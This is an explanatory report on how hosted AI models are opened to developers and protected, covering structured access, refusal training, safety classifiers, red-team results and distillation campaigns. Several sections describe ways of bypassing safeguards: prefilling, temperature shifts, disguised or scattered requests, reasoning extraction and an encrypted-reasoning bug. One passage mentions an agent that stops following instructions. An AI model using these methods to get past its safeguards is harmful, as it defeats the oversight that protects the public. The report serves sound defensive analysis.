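# Giving outside developers access to hosted AI models while keeping the safeguards in place

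## How hosted models are opened to outsiders and where their safeguards sit

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's servers and is used by customers over a network. The provider is the company that trained the model and sets the rules for its use. It sells the model's answers but keeps the weights, the numbers in which training has stored the model's abilities. A developer building a tutoring app or a coding tool writes software that sends text to the model and gets text back. Outside developers use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models in this way.

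Unlike hosted models, open-weight models have parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that a provider can publish a hosted model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month from a single site.

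Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the filter that came with it, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried to build open-weight models that resist this retraining, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), others have undone the resistance with fewer than 100 training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards as "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones.

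Hosting a model makes its safeguards easier to keep in place, but it does not make them impossible to remove. Casper and colleagues mention in a footnote that several of the tampering experiments they cite used the retraining services that providers sell for hosted models. Open-weight models also limit what any safeguard on a hosted model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimates that, as of November 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, so a determined person whom a provider turns away today may find a similar ability in a downloadable model some months later.

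### Structured access

The theory behind hosting as a safety measure is called structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, University of Oxford, 2022) describes it as building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", by technical and often bureaucratic means. The aim is to prevent people from using the system harmfully, intentionally or not, and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

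Each aim needs its own controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, and they can be built into the software or the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its language model giving medical diagnoses could strip medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls. The developer keeps the weights and training code private, secures its servers, and perhaps caps the number of questions one customer can ask.

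Shevlane argues for hosting on the grounds that software is both information and a tool. People can copy a file of weights, and they can also run it on the right computer to do useful work. Publishing the file gives away both the information and the tool. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they judged too often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full. Withholding part of the information could not separate good uses from bad ones. A hosted service has a chance of doing so, because users get the tool's output one request at a time and the provider can inspect each request.

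The provider of a hosted model can also still withdraw or narrow access after harm shows up. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, they are already irreversible.

Shevlane acknowledges that all this gives providers a great deal of power. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that providers enforce. He adds that publishing the weights would not share out the power to make rules, but only free each user from them. That is a better argument against open release than a defence of the providers. Until somebody else sets the rules, the company that sells access also decides who gets it and on what terms.

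### From reviewing applications to monitoring traffic

OpenAI's terms for GPT-3, the language model that was Shevlane's main example, changed quickly. At first OpenAI wanted to know what each developer was building. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and ruled out others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, including tools for writing social media posts. It would probably have approved a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it was keen to keep developers from building open-ended chatbots. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates the detailed case-by-case requirements to 12 March 2021.

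OpenAI loosened access to its API in steps. (An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed format in which one program makes requests of another.) On 18 November 2021 it announced, in *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, that developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment straight away, though it still reviewed applications before they went live. On 25 October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. Its registration form also required applications launching immediately to send end-user IDs, codes that distinguish one user's requests from another's. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would look for violations with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring.

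OpenAI said better safeguards allowed it to widen access in 2021. The number of developers probably mattered too, because by then OpenAI counted tens of thousands on its platform, and reading a description of every product takes staff. Reviewing an application before anyone uses it shows what the developer says it will do, while monitoring covers what people actually send, including uses the developer didn't foresee, but only after requests start to arrive. Under rules in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI still requires prior approval in some cases, including national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and intermediaries that pass other people's requests to its models. It checks most other developers by monitoring their traffic.

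### The path of one request

Providers today open three things to outside developers: an inference endpoint, a fine-tuning interface and documentation. The inference endpoint is the network address where developers send requests and receive the model's answers. The fine-tuning interface lets customers upload examples that the provider uses to train the model further, and the retrained version stays on the provider's servers. The documentation tells developers how to use both, what the model does badly and which protections they must add themselves. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, recommends that providers cover intended uses, limitations and steps to reduce risk. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI separates the safeguards it applies from those it leaves to developers, and offers developers a free tool for screening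 text.

A chemistry tutoring app might run on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. When a student types a question, the app adds its instructions and the key that identifies the developer's account. If the developer has followed the advice in OpenAI's documentation, the app also attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for that student that is scrambled so it doesn't reveal their name or email address. The app then sends all of this to the inference endpoint.

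At the endpoint, OpenAI can reject requests from a suspended account or a single blocked safety identifier. Otherwise, the account's access tier determines which models, functions and safeguard settings the customer gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety documentation, describes looser settings for vetted security specialists and life-science organisations, with monitoring still on. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, OpenAI sets stricter limits on what the model will help with.

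Next the request reaches the model, whose weights have been trained to refuse harmful requests without an outside filter. OpenAI turned off its production filters to test this layer alone against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a blocked answer out of a model. Across five sets of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused between 5.8% and 59%, but the comparison is biased in Astra's favor because the attacking models had produced the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models.

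An attacker who keeps trying can still get past a model with a 91.5% refusal rate. If ten prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why providers do not rely on refusal training alone.

Safety classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. On Astra, a fast classifier first flags conversations that touch on biological, chemical or cyber risks. It passes them to a slower model, trained to reason about safety rules, which can block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers reads patterns in Astra's internal activity while it writes. If those patterns suggest that the answer will become harmful, the system stops sending text to the user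 until a further check clears it. The user may notice only a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used similar classifiers on both the inputs and outputs of its own service to block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

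Once an answer has passed the checks and reached the student, the last safeguard is a later review of logs. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain the request, the answer and the classifiers' results. Reviewers can detect misuse that no check on a single message could, because, as OpenAI notes in its analysis of cyber threats, a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. Depending on what reviewers find, the provider can monitor the account more closely, tighten its settings or ban it. Reviewers have much less to examine when a customer is approved for zero data retention, because the provider does not store that customer's requests and answers.

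The safeguards act in four places: the weights, the classifiers around the model, the customer's account and the logs. Anthropic divided the work differently in an October 2024 entry on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, where it planned four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower background monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and quickly responding to new jailbreaks. This list leaves out refusal training and splits later review into two layers, but its components are still largely the ones OpenAI describes. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI says it left details that might help attackers out of the public version.

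### Removal, bypass and copying

A safeguard on a hosted model can fail in three ways, and the remedies differ.

Removal means changing a model or its service so that a safeguard no longer works on any request. Customers of a hosted service cannot reach the classifiers, which run on the provider's machines. The weights are more exposed because a fine-tuning interface lets customers change them. Customers can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless, commonly used datasets can have this effect. They raise this as a risk of open-weight models, but it also applies to hosted models that customers retrain. The remaining protection depends largely on filter persistence, which means that the provider's filters keep running unchanged when a customer alters the model, the settings or the route of access. If they do, they can still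 block harmful content when the model no longer refuses to produce it.

In a bypass, the user gets a blocked answer even though every safeguard is still running, usually by means of a jailbreak. OpenAI considers it likely that any model built on deep learning has some "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. In its own searches on Astra, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing software exploits, and the company says it put mitigations in place. The provider of a hosted model can make such a fix once, on its own servers, for every customer, while the makers of an open-weight model can only publish a fix and hope that people install it.

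Someone can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without altering the original service, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. OpenAI warns in its policies that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. Each request can look harmless, so refusal training and classifiers may not stop the copying. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries as one defence. OpenAI's rules also forbid using its outputs to train models meant as alternatives to its own, or using its models to grade or select training data for them, so the ban is about competition as much as danger. The owner of a copy can run it without any filter, and the original provider can neither monitor it nor switch it off.

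## What an inference endpoint lets a developer see and control

What an inference endpoint accepts and returns partly determines how easily a customer can copy the hosted model or weaken its refusals. A developer's request contains instructions and settings as well as the end user's question, and the response can include other information along with the answer.

### What the developer sets

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the model processes before the user's first message. In the chemistry tutoring app, the developer might use it to tell the model to stick to chemistry and give hints before solutions. This adds a safeguard by narrowing what the app will do. A system prompt can also work against refusal training by describing a setting in which a harmful request sounds legitimate. Providers therefore train their models to put the provider's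 rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. That ranking also comes from training, so it can fail just as refusals can. No system prompt can switch off a safety classifier that runs outside the model.

Sampling settings control how random the answer is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scores every possible next token, and a sampling algorithm picks one. The best-known setting is temperature. At a temperature of zero, the algorithm always picks the top-scoring token, while higher temperatures give lower-scoring tokens a better chance (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). A developer wants a low temperature for extracting dates from invoices but may want a higher one for brainstorming product names.

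Temperature also affects refusals. Suppose the model can start its response with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token scores two points higher. The standard formula divides each score by the temperature and makes a token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the result. With the same weights, the model then starts a refusal 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. These scores are invented, but they show why a refusal rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

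With prefilling, the developer writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. This helps developers control the format. For example, an answer that already begins with an opening bracket will probably continue as structured data that a program can parse. But refusals usually come in the first few words of an answer, and the developer can now write those words, so prefilling interferes with refusal training more directly than any other setting. A provider can reject prefilled answers and give developers another way to control the format.

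Tool use connects the model to other software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments (the search terms, say), and the developer's software runs the tool and returns the result. Safeguards then have to handle actions as well as words, and text that neither the developer nor the user wrote. Text can also leave the model through tool arguments, where a classifier that reads only final answers would miss it. OpenAI's classifiers now scan tool arguments for leaked reasoning before the developer receives them, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

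### What comes back

Most chat applications stream their answers, so the endpoint sends text piece by piece while the model is still writing. Users can start reading at once, but if the provider checks only the finished answer, they may already have seen text that the check would block. The provider therefore has to check the text as it appears or hold some of it back. OpenAI holds text back by pausing during some higher-risk GPT-6 Astra answers.

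An endpoint can also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token and its most likely alternatives. Developers use them as a rough measure of confidence. If the tutoring app marks a student's answer correct with a probability of only 55%, it might pass the answer to a teacher. Someone testing jailbreaks can use the same probabilities to see how close the model came to answering a request it refused.

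Token probabilities also help someone trying to copy the model. If the model gives one word a 70% chance of coming next, a copier who receives token probabilities can read that figure from a single response. A copier who sees only finished answers would have to repeat the request about 320 times to estimate it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

The reasoning text that recent models write before their final answer is probably the most valuable output for anyone trying to copy a model. Developers want to see it because it helps them find where a long task went wrong. OpenAI withholds the exact text, which it calls protected reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, someone who extracts it may learn things the final answer left out, and can use it to copy what the model does. Hidden reasoning therefore matters for the filters too,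 because a classifier that clears a final answer has not necessarily cleared the reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI tightened its handling of reasoning text in 2026. If a user or an agent edits an earlier message, the API now drops the reasoning that followed it. O'Shei explains that this prevents callers from changing the framing to get the model to spell out its earlier reasoning.

### How abilities travel without the safeguards

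Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. AI companies regularly use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another model.

A copier might start with one skill, such as fixing software bugs, and send the hosted model (the "teacher") thousands of tasks that require it. The copier saves each task with its answer, then trains a second model (the "student") on these pairs, which doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token in a saved answer more probable, given the task and the text so far. With enough good examples, the student gets better at fixing bugs that were not in the collection.

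Only text passes from teacher to student. The student can learn a method for tracking down a bug because the method appears in the text. A safety classifier stays on the provider's servers, and an answer it has let through looks the same as one it never checked. Account checks and monitoring logs don't appear in the answers either. A student trained on refusals will learn to refuse, but someone copying the teacher's bug fixes won't collect many refusals and can delete those they do. The student's owner then has to build new safeguards or go without them.

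Many model owners do not build adequate safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's example is Zhipu (Z.AI), a Chinese company it accuses of distilling the cyber abilities of leading US models.

Richer outputs make this easier because the student can learn more from each example. The final answer to a mathematics problem might be a single number, while the reasoning shows the steps that led there, many of which will work on other problems. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper proposing a defence, described harvesting such text as a "strategic vulnerability" for the companies that run leading models.

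OpenAI used coding and defensive security tasks to compare student models trained on another model's exact reasoning with students trained on high-level summaries. Both groups then received a small amount of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. O'Shei reports that the students trained on exact reasoning did better. But hiding the full text gives only limited protection. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a copier who trains the student further can get comparable gains from less complete material.

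That makes the number of harvested answers important. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. A provider can't control a rival's computing power, but it can try to detect when somebody is collecting answers in bulk.

### Harvesting on a large scale

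In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding and tool use. It attributes more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training.

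Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Little of this would stand out in a single request. One prompt that Anthropic gives as typical asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which many honest customers also want. Anthropic looked instead for tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill, from accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, suggests that ordinary misuse filters fit this problem poorly. It describes cases chosen for being notable or novel, and the only one that involved Anthropic's more heavily protected Fable or Mythos-class models was a case of illicit distillation.

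Per-account limits do not help much either. Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and a July 2026 campaign against OpenAI was spread even more thinly. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days. No sensible usage cap would stop an average of four prompts per user. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The users wanted protected reasoning and had found a way to recover it without breaking the encryption or getting into OpenAI's databases.

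The evidence about who was responsible varies in quality. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses and request data to the three companies, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

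In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the details cannot be right. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1's release early that year. The companies' own reports give good evidence of large-scale harvesting, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it.

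### What the providers changed

Anthropic's response in February focused on detection. It built classifiers to recognise distillation patterns, including attempts to draw out reasoning, and tools to spot coordinated accounts. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people had exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

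After the July campaign, OpenAI banned the accounts involved, improved its signup controls and expanded network monitoring. It also fixed the bug that let users carry encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and recover it in another. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said other AI models had the same weakness and that it had shared information with the Frontier Model Forum.

By October, Anthropic had early evidence that its newer methods had cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so the figure would leave out a campaign disguised as ordinary traffic.

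OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held outside the test, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each piece of reasoning instead of about two. This is a large improvement because distillation takes many thousands of examples, and each failed attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice. But real attackers will change their methods, and the fix doesn't protect the final answers, which customers have to be able to read.

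Another defence the US agencies recommend is to subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less. This may not work, since the agencies' advisory says that the companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers without knowing why, whereas a block would at least tell them that something had happened. Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its own new system below 0.1%, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. If that rate is per request, the system could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million harmless requests.

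### The rules on using outputs

Providers also forbid copying in their contracts. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit customers from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, subject to an exception. Under the usage policies in force since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's ban on training substitute models with its outputs also covers training tasks, scoring rubrics and practice environments for reinforcement learning that customers make with its models. The ban applies even to people who do this work for somebody else and never train a model, and to outputs first collected for an evaluation and later used for training. A separate rule forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards.

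These rules are contractual, and Helen Toner (2026) described the campaigns to a US Senate committee in April as breaches of the companies' terms of service. A provider can close the accounts of a company that breaks the rules, but this is a weak penalty against a foreign rival that can open thousands more, and US lawmakers have looked for stronger ones. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter adversarial distillation, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

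Restrictions on outputs also affect users and researchers who aren't copying anything. O'Shei argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If users can't see the reasoning, an agent that has stopped following instructions may run longer before anyone steps in. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers in 2023 and found that some had dropped projects because they could not get enough access to suitable models. They recommended research interfaces that would show token probabilities and offer a choice of sampling algorithms, at least to sufficiently trusted people.

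OpenAI responds that customers may still use its models for research, software development, evaluation and benchmarking within the rules, and that it can grant exceptions to specific partners. Anthropic says it is designing its countermeasures not to degrade the service for legitimate customers. These assurances are adequate for someone who wants to compare models on a set of test questions, since that requires only final answers. Bucknall and Trager themselves found that basic sampling was sufficient for many evaluations at the time. The assurances are less useful to researchers who study the reasoning itself and to independent testers, whose "unsolicited safety testing" OpenAI's policies also prohibit. Both groups need permission from a provider that may not welcome their findings.

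The reply on competition is even weaker. OpenAI defends its training rules on safety grounds, but they would bar a rival from training a substitute on its outputs even if the rival added excellent safeguards. The safety argument would justify a narrower rule requiring anyone who distils a powerful model to give the copy comparable safeguards.

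## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Safety classifiers screen the text that goes into and comes out of the hosted model, while system prompts, sampling settings and prefilled answers act on the model itself. Anthropic's classifiers are a convenient example because the company has described them in two research papers.

### From text to a score

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, it classed explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and scaling up production of restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model without safety training then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used the results to retrain smaller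 language models to grade text.

Their input classifier reads the request before the model answers. Their output classifier reads the answer as it appears and produces a new score after every token, which estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the score rises above a fixed threshold, the system stops sending text. When a student asks the chemistry tutoring app why zinc fizzes in acid, the score might stay around 0.01 throughout. If an answer drifted towards making a nerve agent, the score might climb from 0.05 to 0.2 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the user would see the opening and nothing more. (These scores are invented.)

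The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole text. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by first training it on each token's score separately, then gradually switching to the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the classifier works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

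The connection between the classifier and the text stream needs testing too. In one trial, an implementation error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's apparent success depended on this error.

After a block, the system can refuse or send the request to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that both options are available with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. If the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a message about the switch. This fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful, because an honest chemist gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. But the provider has to be confident that the weaker model's answer is safe.

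### Why changing the prompt doesn't switch the filter off

A classifier outside the model has its own weights and grades the conversation as text. If a system prompt tells the model to ignore its rules, the classifier scores that instruction like any other text. Temperature and prefilling can change the answer, but the classifier still grades the resulting text. A jailbreak might get the model to explain how to make a poison in the voice of a fictional chemist, but the answer the classifier grades would still contain the instructions.

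Sharma and colleagues found some evidence for this when they paid people to attack their system. The successful attacks did not include several well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered models but leave the harmful request in plain view. The most successful participants mostly reworded questions to look innocent, or got very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader but were not much use.

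Prompts can still fool a classifier, because it is also a trained model with blind spots. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the request.

The disguises made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may get bad advice. The large difference between the two attacks also suggests that somebody could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

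### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more legitimate work. A classifier can eliminate either error alone by blocking everything or nothing, so a test of safeguards has to count both. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that does this by measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

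Even a low false positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38% of the harmless requests, it stops about 3,800 of them, and 98% of its blocks are mistakes. At 0.05%, it stops about 500 harmless requests, and 84% of its blocks are mistakes. The number of harmful requests is invented, but the two false positive rates are close to what Anthropic reported for its 2025 and 2026 systems.

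Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. At any fixed limit, larger classifiers with more training data generally caught more jailbreaks. A provider can therefore reduce both false positives and missed jailbreaks if it pays for more computing power.

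False positives also affect some users more than an average across all users would suggest. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the tutoring app would probably have more answers wrongly blocked than a tool for writing birthday cards.

### What Anthropic measured in 2025

Sharma and colleagues reported on two systems, and their best-known results are split between them. The first system was a very strict prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service, so the company could not have sold it.

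The second system was practical. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the paper, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers running. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing answers. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

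In a public demonstration in February 2025, people tested the practical system by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It withstood their attempts for five days, but by the end of the week four of 339 participants had answers to all eight, one of them using a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader had told participants when an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the result showed that determined people could get past a system against which machine-generated prompts had succeeded only 4.4% of the time.

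Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. The best participant against the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same method works across the steps. However, real steps are not independent, and someone who gets six answers may find the other four elsewhere.

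### What the January 2026 version changed

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request and so is more likely to recognise a disguised answer. This took 50% more compute to run. They then added a first stage that uses little compute, reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges freely because it never refuses anything itself.

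Finally, they used a linear probe as the first stage. A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, into a harm score. It adds almost no computation because the main model produces those activations anyway. In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the score was 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe passed on.

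| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk bypasses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing power. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. It also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design. Both systems without a probe refused harmless queries less often than the final one.

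The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. A high-risk bypass is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 such bypasses on average, but if they occurred at random, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in more than 1,700 hours. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

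The probe is also harder to keep working when customers fine-tune a model. It reads one particular model's activations, which fine-tuning could shift, so a provider would need to test the probe again afterward, unlike an external classifier, which works the same way whichever model produced the text.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to a hosted model. Refusal training misses 10% of them, or 100, and a classifier misses 5%, or 50. If their errors are independent, the classifier misses 5% of the 100 that got past the model, so five requests succeed, or 0.5% of the total. But if the two safeguards fail on the same requests, all 50 of the classifier's misses could be among those 100, and 5% of the total would succeed.

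These figures are illustrative, but the rule behind them is general:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the model missed)

The last term is 5% in the first case and 50% in the second. A provider that tests each layer separately and multiplies the results could therefore underestimate its risk tenfold.

Some prompts that get past a model's own safeguards will probably also get past its classifier. A company may build the classifier from the same family of models as the one it guards, so a disguised request that confuses one may confuse the other. Attackers also adapt, and keep the prompts that get past both.

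Cunningham and colleagues reduced the overlap by combining the probe with an external classifier. On a set of jailbreak attempts, these two ranked the exchanges less similarly than two external classifiers did. The combination also stopped more attacks than two external classifiers together, even though the probe takes very little compute. They attribute this to the probe picking up signals that the text alone does not provide.

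Sharma and colleagues measured the combined effect on a sample of prompts from their human testers. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. The success rate was low even without safety training, probably because testers had changed the meaning of questions to get them past the safeguards.

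### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. *Behold Mythos!* lists a further category, building cutting-edge AI, that was not in the launch announcement. Because the two versions differed largely in their safeguards, anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's classifiers could use capabilities that Anthropic had meant only for approved partners.

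Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 a large "safety margin", setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. They allow many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, but block a large fraction as part of the margin. They are not meant to block benign work, such as debugging, but sometimes do.

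The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

Before the release, participants in an external reward programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but Anthropic said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds that, according to the model's documentation, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

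### The bypass and the export controls

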